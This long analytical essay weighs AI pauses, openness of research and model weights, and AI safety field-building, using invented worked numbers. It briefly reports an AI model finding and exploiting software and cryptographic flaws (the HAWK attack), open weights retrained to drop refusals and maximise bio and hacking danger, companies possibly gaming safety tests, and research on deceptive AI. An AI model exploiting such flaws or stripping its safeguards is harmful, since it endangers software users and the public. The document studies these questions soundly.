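A pause also leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered diseases, nuclear war and the misuse of existing AI, some of which a well-behaved superintelligence could help to prevent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers, which add up year by year, against the single large risk of launching AGI. As Bostrom summarises the model, it is time to launch when another year of waiting would reduce the launch risk by only as much as the other dangers would add.

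If the risk from launching an AI starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity in any year, the best time to launch is after about 22 years, when the launch risk is just under 1 percent. If the other dangers total 0.5 percent a year, the best time is after seven or eight years, when the launch risk is about 4.5 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational.

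Given the same 10 percent risk and the same progress in safety, Bostrom's basic formula favors an immediate launch. The two answers differ because Bostrom counts the deaths of people now alive, while the other calculation counts only the survival of humanity, which ordinary deaths do not threaten. Someone who is unsure about pausing may therefore be more unsure about ethics than about AI. In a forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone defending it wrote that they would not, all things considered, endorse its focus on existing people.

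The philosopher Toby Ord raises a question about progress in general that few people discuss. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines that science, technology, institutions and morals all move forward by one year. Suppose that humanity has four periods left, each better than the one before, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The total is 10. Skipping ahead by one period has a different result depending on what brings the future to an end:

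- If an outside event such as an asteroid ends it on a fixed date, people get 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total is 14, a gain of 4.
- If people end it themselves by inventing something deadly, the end arrives one period earlier too. They get 2, 3 and 4, which makes 9, a loss of 1.

Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear the same album minus the song you skipped. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and historical evidence that progress has improved lives can't settle that question.

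The two possibilities do not cancel just because we can't choose between them. If each has a probability of one half, the expected gain in this example is (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 1) = 1.5. The expected gain is zero only if the fixed ending has a probability of 20 percent. A different final period would change that percentage.

A pause in AI holds back one technology while safety research and institutions continue, so it is not simply Ord's case in reverse. Ord calls speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and his argument leaves open whether a particular change of this kind is good. But his question still applies. If AI is what would end humanity's future, delaying it may add time. Otherwise, the delay may only postpone better years and leave humanity with fewer of them before the end.

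### Adding up three different pauses

None of these considerations has a precise counterpart in which pausing and continuing are swapped. Swapping them in the overhang story would mean that continuing to train large models leaves a stock of unused chips, which makes no sense, and in the racing story it would mean that a company loses its lead by not stopping. The size of each effect also depends on different facts, such as how quickly methods improve, how close the rivals are and how many people die each year.

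The following estimates are invented only to show how the sum works. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the probability of a catastrophe from stopping for one year. In the unilateral pause, one company with a month's lead stops alone. In the conditional pause, one country's law stops any developer whose model crosses a danger threshold. In the verified pause, all the leading countries stop and inspect one another.

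| Effect on catastrophe risk | Unilateral | Conditional | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | −0.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Stronger institutions | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Overhang | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Loss of the lead | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Longer exposure to other dangers | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** | **−0.9** | **−1.7** |

The unilateral pause gains little because other companies carry on, so the world gets hardly any extra time. The conditional pause gains the most from safety research because it begins later, when researchers have more capable models to study. It still suffers from foreign competition, and if losing the lead subtracted more than 1.9 points, it would do more harm than good. The verified pause nearly removes that problem, but it has other dangers that the table leaves out. Bostrom fears that a tightly enforced global ban might become permanent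 or lead to some kind of world tyranny. If that risk subtracts more than 1.7 points, the verified pause would also do more harm than good.

In this example, each pause changes the risk by a definite total. Someone asked about "a pause" without being told which one might well say that it could change the risk by anything from −1.7 to +1.2 points. That whole spread comes from the vague question, even though it looks like an imprecise credence around zero.

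The delayed benefits need a separate calculation because they are measured in lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, the conditional pause saves 72 million lives in expectation by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, and the verified pause saves 136 million by lowering it by 1.7 points. Both save more lives than a year's delay would lose, even if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death in that year. A pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points for each year of delay. Someone who also counts future generations will accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

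The participant in the 2023 debate who argued most fully for a conditional pause expected it to win more support, because most people agree that nobody should build a clearly dangerous system and because it would not require anyone to stop anything they are already doing. Governments might also be willing to pause for longer as the evidence of danger grows. However, companies may game the tests, and the threshold may be set too high to stop a dangerous system in time.

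The proposals of late 2026 are just as varied. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down. Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on the capabilities of future AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will also delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's promise to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. He objects to how little the promise achieves. A two-week wait is unlikely to cost Anthropic its lead, so its net effect may well be positive but still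 far too small.

Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This plan does not fit in one column of the table, because it begins as a national pause and becomes either a verified pause or a slow race. Its value depends heavily on how likely the talks are to succeed and how much of the American lead is left if they fail.

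An agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic system of computing records is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further checks. If they are right, a verified pause should shrink the leading company's lead only slightly, at least over the other companies that take part.

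### Does calling for a pause backfire?

Campaigning for a pause may be harmful even if a pause would be beneficial, or the reverse. Bostrom lists ways a campaign could do harm even if it fails. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. Talk of how powerful AI will be may push countries to compete harder for it. AI companies may become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers. He also says a campaign could help by leading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to stopping.

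The advocate of conditional pauses opposed public campaigns for a similar reason. He thought the best alignment research happens inside AI companies, and that public pressure would make them do what looked good instead of what worked. If the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, burdensome rules might drive companies to let AI systems improve themselves, which he expected to be much more dangerous. He listed five disadvantages of campaigning and only one advantage, that more would get done. But he called that advantage huge and told readers not to judge by the number of points on each side. The same advice applies to lists of equal length, which do not necessarily cancel.

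The invented figures show how much the side effects can matter. Suppose that a campaign has a 5 percent chance of bringing about the verified pause and a 5 percent chance of merely shaming one company into stopping alone. The expected change in risk is

(0.05 × −1.7) + (0.05 × 1.2) = −0.025 points.

Side effects that raised the risk by as little as 0.03 points would make a useful campaign harmful. Someone can therefore support a verified pause but oppose campaigning for "a pause", or support a campaign only if it is specifically for a verified one.

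Events since 2023 are some evidence against the fear that early warnings would discredit the people who gave them. The open letter of that year called for a pause of at least six months, and no catastrophe followed, yet in 2026 leading figures at both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow down. This does not show that the campaign worked, because Amodei gives the recent acceleration and the incident with OpenAI's agents as his reasons, and both might have persuaded him without the letter.

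### Signatures, pebbles and dust

Even with a precise proposal, a person may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on how little we can foresee of our effects on the far future, uses that open letter, which nearly 34,000 people signed, to ask what such a person believes. Suppose you give the signers' opinion some weight, but after considering everything else you still can't tell whether a pause would help. Then the number of signatures rises to 40,000, which gives you slightly more reason to think a pause is good. Should you now support it?

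Suppose 6,000 more people sign a call to pause AI development, and this is 2 percent more likely if a pause helps than if it doesn't. If your credence that a pause helps was exactly 0.5, it rises to about 0.505 by Bayes' theorem, which is enough to break the tie in favor of a pause. But if your credence was the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, it becomes roughly 0.304 to 0.704, and you are as undecided as before. DiGiovanni thinks the second description fits better, because 6,000 more signatures would not settle the matter for most people who feel torn. If so, the arguments for and against a pause had not cancelled out for them.

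One critic replies that signatures are some evidence for him if their number grows faster than he expected. He admits that his opinion on pausing would go back and forth both before and after the increase, but he attributes this to further thought, since each new argument he considers moves his credence more than 6,000 names do. He holds that he has a precise credence at each moment and can reasonably act on the one he has when he stops thinking.

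The critic then offered his own example, in which Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which one weighs more. She is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right. But English speakers read from left to right, so she may have favored the left. The critic sees no reason to think either consideration is stronger, so he assigns both piles the same expected weight, although he would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same. Alice then takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to him. He concludes that the left pile is probably heavier, because an object chosen at random is more likely to come from the heavier pile, and removing one pebble is unlikely to change which pile is heavier.

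The reasoning is sound if heavier piles tend to contain more objects and Alice chose at random from all the objects. If one pile has 60 objects and the other 40, the pebble raises the probability that the left pile is larger from 50 percent to 60 percent.

One of the judges of the competition the critic had entered thought this was the wrong test. The pebble is much better evidence than Alice's handedness or reading habits, so it outweighs them whether or not they cancel. A proper test needs trivial evidence. Suppose instead that a light wind blows a little dust from pile B onto pile A. Someone who would now bet that B is lighter, while still holding serious and conflicting reasons about the piles, has treated those reasons as exactly balanced.

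The judge is right about the pebble. The pebble does not even settle the question for everyone. If your credence that the left pile is larger ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 at the start, it now ranges from about 0.39 to 0.78, so you may still be undecided. But the critic would accept the bet on the dust. He says he can't imagine finding two cases unequal in strength without finding one of them stronger. DiGiovanni answered that he had offered the signatures to illustrate what follows from having imprecise credences, not to argue for having them. His argument for imprecise credences is that any definite number would be arbitrary.

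So the test shows what a person's attitude is, but not whether it is correct. Alice's piles are also much closer to a symmetrical case than a pause is. The critic knows almost nothing about the piles, and swapping "left" and "right" would barely change what he knows, so he can reasonably expect a balance and base his decision on the dust. Swapping "pause" and "continue" changes nearly everything he knows about overhang, rival developers and time for safety research, so he would need estimates of those effects to support a precise credence of one half about a pause.

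Larger changes to a proposal can settle whether to support it, even when more signatures would not. In the invented table, persuading other countries to join and accept inspections reduces the harm from losing the lead from 1.0 points to 0.2. Someone who feels torn about a national pause, and would still feel torn after 6,000 more signatures, might support it without hesitation if China agreed to stop too.

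## Publishing or withholding AI research and models

AI developers have to decide how much of their work to share, whether or not they slow down. Publishing a method or a model lets outsiders find its faults and spreads its benefits beyond a few companies. It also helps careless developers catch up and may give dangerous abilities to people who will misuse them. These considerations don't necessarily cancel out, because "publishing" covers several acts with different effects.

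### What a developer can share

When Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), most leading developers presented their work at conferences and posted their papers online. He asked whether more openness would be good for the world and concluded that this depends on what a developer shares and how far ahead we look.

| What the developer shares | Near term | Long term |
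|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good, because useful techniques spread faster | Probably raises the risk, because the race becomes closer |
| Data | Much like code, but with privacy to protect | Much like code, though many data sets suit only one use |
| Safety methods | Good | Good, unless they reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
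| Goals and governance | Good | Good, because rivals have less reason to cut corners |

In the near term, sharing lets more people use the software, since copying it costs almost nothing. Over several years, the effect on the pace of research depends on who shares. Requiring every company to share might reduce the profits that pay for research, and Bostrom could not tell whether it would speed up or slow down progress. A single developer who chose to share would probably speed it up.

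His main long-term worry is the last stage of the race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader's lead shrinks. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer who is only a month ahead can't do that work without letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

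Bostrom thought that openness would have only a modest effect on when superintelligence arrives. That effect still matters a great deal to someone who cares mostly about people now alive, since some of them will die before then. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more that openness makes the race to build superintelligence closer.

### Effects that look like a tie

Bostrom considers the argument that secrecy is dangerous because outside experts can't help make a secret system safer. But they also can't help make it more capable, so "it may look like a tie."

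If outsiders help safety and capability equally, powerful AI still arrives sooner, which may be good or bad. Bostrom also gives two reasons to think they would help safety more. First, developers soon find out whether a system works, but they can fool themselves for much longer about whether it is safe, so an outside view should correct more mistakes about safety. Second, outsiders may care more about the public good than people who profit from the product. The second reason reverses if the developer is exceptionally altruistic, but Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are.

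He is less careful about the near-term dangers of military AI, surveillance and fragile automated systems. For each, he writes that good effects seem "perhaps at least equally plausible." Automated weapons might spare civilians, for instance, and surveillance might reduce crime. These benefits are real possibilities, but they are not precise counterparts of the harms, and he estimates the size of neither. He concludes that faster AI is good in the near term mainly because of broad economic gains, but this holds only if the harms are not much larger than the benefits he sets against them.

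The effects of openness on power also appear to balance. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it harder for one developer to monopolize the benefits. But who gains the most influence from openness depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, sharing algorithms leaves the advantage with those who can afford the most chips, such as governments and large companies. If a key idea is missing, sharing everything else may allow a small team to win by finding it.

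He illustrates the second possibility with a simple model. Say that a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding any given key idea within some period. A team of ten then has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If building advanced AI takes five key ideas and everyone works in secret, each competitor must find all five. A team with a 65% chance of finding each idea is then (0.65 / 0.1)⁵, or about 12,000, times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher with a 10% chance. If others have already published four of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how openness could shift power either towards large organizations or away from them. Evidence about whether chips or ideas limit progress would show which is more likely.

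### Attackers, defenders and marginal risk

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked when published research helps people who misuse a technology more than people who guard against misuse. The answer depends partly on whether a good defense exists, and partly on whether attackers would have made the same discovery on their own, in which case withholding the research protects nobody.

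Disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the software's makers can then fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it held for AI. There may be no comparable fix when a new method makes it easy to imitate someone's voice.

AI has since made the conclusion less certain for software too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. It adds that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and repair them all. Disclosing a flaw helps defenders only if someone acts on it, so if repairs take longer as reports pile up, publishing may favor attackers even though it would have favored defenders a few years ago.

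The risk of releasing a model also depends on what attackers could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the misuse that an openly released model adds beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow. Showing that a model can explain how to make a poison doesn't establish marginal risk if a library book explains it equally well.

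*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of Kapoor and Bommasani's method for assessing the risk a model adds. An assessor specifies the threat, then examines the risk and defenses that exist without the model. The assessor then estimates how much risk the model adds and how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly measured the added risk.

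They judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases, including the use of AI to find software flaws, but expected this to change as models improved. A model with the abilities of Mythos would need a new assessment. Anthropic still had not released Mythos in late July 2026, according to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

### Open model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, study how it works or retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can't monitor or stop these uses. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control among the advantages of releasing weights, and weighs them against a growing potential for misuse.

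A developer can measure some of that potential by trying to misuse its own model before releasing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of the open models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

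This tested marginal risk directly, and a low result is a much better reason for a release than a general remark that openness has benefits too. But the test measured what people could do with the weights at the time, and they may be able to do more with the same weights later, with better tools and training methods.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. Developers sometimes infer that a release hardly matters, since someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. A short gap between releases reduces the benefits of the first one as well as its harm, so the decision matters less, but a release that does more harm than good is still harmful overall. Suppose a release would do 4 units of good and 5 units of harm each month until a comparable open model appears. The net harm is 3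 units if one appears after three months and 120 units if none appears for ten years.

If defenders use the gap, it can change the release from net harmful to net beneficial. Companies with access to a closed model for three months can repair many of the flaws it finds before attackers get an open model that finds the same ones. The same release might then do only 2 units of harm a month and 4 units of good.

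Judging each release by its marginal risk also ignores how small risks add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its model added little risk beyond what was already available, but together they have added one percentage point. Whoever sets the rules for all ten should therefore consider the total.

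Some benefits of open weights also depend more than others on a public release. Outside researchers need detailed access to a model to look for hidden faults, and interpretability researchers usually need the weights. A developer could give approved researchers that access without letting everyone download the model. This would do little to disperse power, because a company that grants access can also withdraw it. Someone who supports open weights mainly for safety research may therefore accept supervised access, while someone who fears that a few companies will control AI has good reason to reject it. But the largest models need so many chips to run that downloading the weights gives most people little independence.

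### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its apparent sender. Its designers built it to resist future quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to attack it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

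Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended security but remove many of HAWK's advantages over its competitors. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

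Publishing the weakness in HAWK was fairly clearly right. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and nobody was relying on it, so attackers had nothing to exploit. NIST avoided adopting a weak standard, and its competition is meant to find such weaknesses. In a separate, earlier NIST competition for other quantum-resistant schemes, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

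The main argument against publishing is that it may teach attackers how to find such attacks with AI. Along with the attack on HAWK, Anthropic described one on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, and released the model's reasoning and some of the prompts. The prompts mostly urged the model to keep looking for something worth publishing, which an attacker with an equally capable model would probably have thought to do anyway. No opposing effect exactly cancels this risk, but it is small compared with the benefit of keeping a weak scheme out of use.

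Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people already rely on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers who know about the flaw do 10 units of harm a month until everyone has replaced the cipher, which takes six months. Publishing at once costs 6 × 10 = 60 units. If the researchers say nothing, there is a 50 percent chance that attackers find the flaw anyway and use it for two years before anyone notices. The replacement then takes another six months, so silence costs

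0.5 × (24 + 6) × 10 = 150.

Now suppose that the cipher is built into so many devices that replacing it takes ten years. Publishing causes 120 × 10 = 1,200 units of harm, while withholding causes 0.5 × (24 + 120) × 10 = 720. The better choice therefore depends on how long replacement takes, which engineers can estimate.

The researchers can also tell the makers privately, as Anthropic told HAWK's designers. If attackers have only a 10 percent chance of learning about the flaw during a six-month replacement, the expected harm is at most 6 units, far less than from publishing at once or saying nothing. Keeping such a secret for ten years among thousands of companies would be harder.

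### METR's redacted evidence

Nobody had to keep the flaw in HAWK secret for long. Deciding what to publish from METR's assessment of Anthropic is harder, because the same evidence could help the public oversee AI development and help competitors accelerate it. METR was able to publish its finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers."

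METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Hardly any of the material redacted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, was important to the report's conclusions.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates progress has sped up to about 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that matters most for deciding how urgently to act.

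Withholding details can change how people read a conclusion. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version could have thought the models were further from that threshold.

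In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. In a letter with the same date and title, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material does not rule out showing it to a committee.

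That is a good reply, because the fear is that rival developers will learn from the evidence, and members of Parliament do not build AI models. Suppose publishing everything would provide 10 units of benefit for oversight and do 12 units of harm through acceleration, a net loss of 2. A confidential copy might provide only 6 units of benefit, because fewer experts could examine it. With a 5 percent chance of a leak, its expected harm is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which leaves a net gain of 5.4. We therefore cannot infer the value of a confidential copy from the near balance between the benefits and harms of publication.

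Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them. A company that could not remove its secrets might refuse to let evaluators in, and then the public would not learn even the main conclusion. He also suggests that Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

Anthropic's side of the trade-off is hard for outsiders to judge. White's letter describes the removed information as both highly commercially sensitive and liable to accelerate others, so the company would have a reason to withhold it even if the danger were small, though this doesn't show that it is. METR has seen the evidence and does not sell AI models, so its opinion on how much each redacted item would help a rival would be more useful than either party's assurance.

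Even the published conclusion may intensify the race. Bostrom cites a simple model in which developers take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, even if they learn nothing about how to build the technology. But governments can hardly respond to an acceleration they haven't been told about. Neither Bostrom nor METR's report settles the overall effect of this kind of openness.

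### When a choice cannot be undone

A developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Bostrom says in a note that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a developer who starts out open gives up a valuable option. *Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with better information.

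Suppose releasing a model's weights is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Releasing them now has an expected value of zero, and so does never releasing them. But the developer could also wait a year, run tests that reveal which value is correct, and release the weights only if it is positive. If the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 7, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which is better than either of the other options.

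Waiting can also help when the developer's credences are imprecise. Let the credence that a release would be good range from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Credence that release is good | Release now | Never release | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 4.9 |

The developer can't rank releasing now against never releasing, because some credences in the range favor the first and others favor the second. But waiting is better than both under every credence in the range. Someone who treats the original two options as tied, or as impossible to compare, and stops there has overlooked the best option.

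The result depends on what the developer learns. If the tests are right only 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 1.8 at a credence of 0.5, and it is no longer better than releasing now across the whole range. At a credence of 0.7, waiting is worth 3.3 and releasing now is worth 4. If the tests are right 55 percent of the time, a developer who starts at 0.5 and follows them can expect to lose 0.3. A company that withholds a model "until we know more" should therefore be able to say what it expects to find out and by when.

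Delay has lasting drawbacks too. Bostrom observes that a developer who remains free to become secretive later cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. If rivals don't trust that promise, they have more reason to race. A company that stays closed for now may also grow so powerful, or so used to secrecy, that it never opens up. The people deciding later will be those who gained from the delay. If there is a 40 percent chance that they will refuse to release a model that has proved safe, waiting in the first example is worth 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 instead of 3.5.

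Withholding the attack on HAWK would have been harder to undo than publishing it. A published attack can't be retracted, but if Anthropic had kept this one secret until governments and companies had adopted HAWK, replacing HAWK would have taken them years.

Anthropic can likewise release METR's evidence at any time. As its methods go out of date, the evidence will become less useful to competitors, which is a reason to publish it after a delay. But it will also become less useful for oversight. If AI research keeps accelerating, a committee that first sees the evidence in 2028 will be able to check whether METR was right, but not use it to make decisions about 2027 models.

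## Building the field of AI safety

Donors who worry about AI can fund research, campaign for laws, or pay for *field-building*, which means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety and supplying the grants, offices and contacts they need. Whether field-building does good depends on what those people do afterward. Some of the people who took early warnings about AI most seriously later founded the companies that now lead its development.

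### How people enter the field

Field-builders run courses, fellowships, university groups and conferences, give grants to people who want to change careers, and produce books and videos for the public. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes how several of these shaped Marius Hobbhahn's career. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 a grant let him start safety research on the side, and in early 2023 he joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced researchers. He concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. He says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

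The main argument for field-building is the *multiplier effect*. If you spend a little time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for life, you nearly double what you would have achieved alone. But if typical safety work does more harm than good, persuading your friend roughly doubles the harm.

Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds these programs. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. For 60 percent of them, the top four influences included a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first, at 25 percent. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the programs, and that people may have thought of those programs because their funder was asking. The survey also couldn't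 reach people who had a bad first impression of AI safety and went elsewhere.

### The size of the field and where trainees go

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the number grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of these did technical research, and 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. McAleese counted the staff of organizations known for AI safety. One reader objected that this leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label. Another, who worked at one of the listed centers, thought that only about a quarter of its 25 staff should count.

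McAleese's estimate of 1,100 people in the field is probably too low. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That would be about nine-tenths of McAleese's estimate. Either the field is much larger than 1,100 or BlueDot defines a safety job more loosely.

Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in AI safety in 2026. *Building the field of AI safety*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, includes a September 2026 announcement that Kairos has raised $50 million. One commenter on Bergal's essay doubts that all this training will produce results in time and expects that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answers that many recruits do useful work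 within a year.

Most trainees seem to stay in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows so far and says about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security. Estimates of how many work on capabilities vary. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, from 2024, reports that three alumni said they did, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic, and a commenter cites a figure of 1.4 percent from that analysis. Someone at MATS gives a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in a capabilities role, which means about 11 percent of the two groups combined work on capabilities. An analyst who looked at more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships quickly estimated that 4.5 percent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A 2025 survey by MATS doesn't settle the question, because alumni chose whether to answer and the results don't define "frontier lab."

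A commenter on Bergal's essay used invented numbers to argue that it would be tolerable for a program to send even many people into capabilities work. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a program that adds 500 to each group lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1.

The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers is the right one to use if doubling the number of capability researchers halves the time until AI becomes dangerous, because the safety work done by then is proportional to that ratio. In the example, it rises from 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10 to 1,500 / 10,500 ≈ 0.14. A program would break even if it produced one safety researcher for every ten people it sent into capabilities research, and MATS does far better than that.

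But the calculation assumes that every capabilities researcher has the same effect. Suppose a program trains 900 people, of whom 800 go into safety and 100 into capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers rises from 0.10 to 1,800 / 10,100 ≈ 0.18. If one of the 100 then founds a company that attracts as much extra effort as 7,900 capabilities researchers, the ratio falls back to 1,800 / 18,000 = 0.10. Surveys of where typical graduates work can't rule this out. The strongest argument against field-building is therefore that a few graduates might found such companies.

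### From warnings to AI companies

In 2011 Bostrom coined the term *attention hazard* for the harm people can do just by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Critics of field-building argue that warnings about powerful AI convinced some people that it was possible and important, so they set out to build it. In the critics' view, these people's companies sped up AI and made a catastrophe more likely.

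The founders knew about the risks. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes Shane Legg giving talks about the dangers of general AI before he co-founded DeepMind. At OpenAI, Musk worried about a small group controlling AI. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which presented itself as a safety company.

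It is harder to show that the warnings caused these people to act. Someone who already wanted to build general AI would naturally take an interest in its dangers. OpenAI also had other wealthy backers, so it might have done much the same without the grant.

There is more direct evidence that people used safety arguments to justify faster progress. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and urged his new colleagues to take language models more seriously. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project that attracted some safety researchers because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Anthropic's first paper described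 a general-purpose assistant the company built to have something to align.

The last step, from faster AI to a greater risk of catastrophe, is hard to establish for the same reasons that it is hard to decide whether a pause would help. The essay is very critical of these companies but expresses no confidence that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Its main conclusion is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power.

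### What would have happened anyway

Researchers at these companies often said that if they didn't do something, someone else would. *What just happened?* points out that this "someone else" was often another company whose researchers also worried about safety and made the same excuse.

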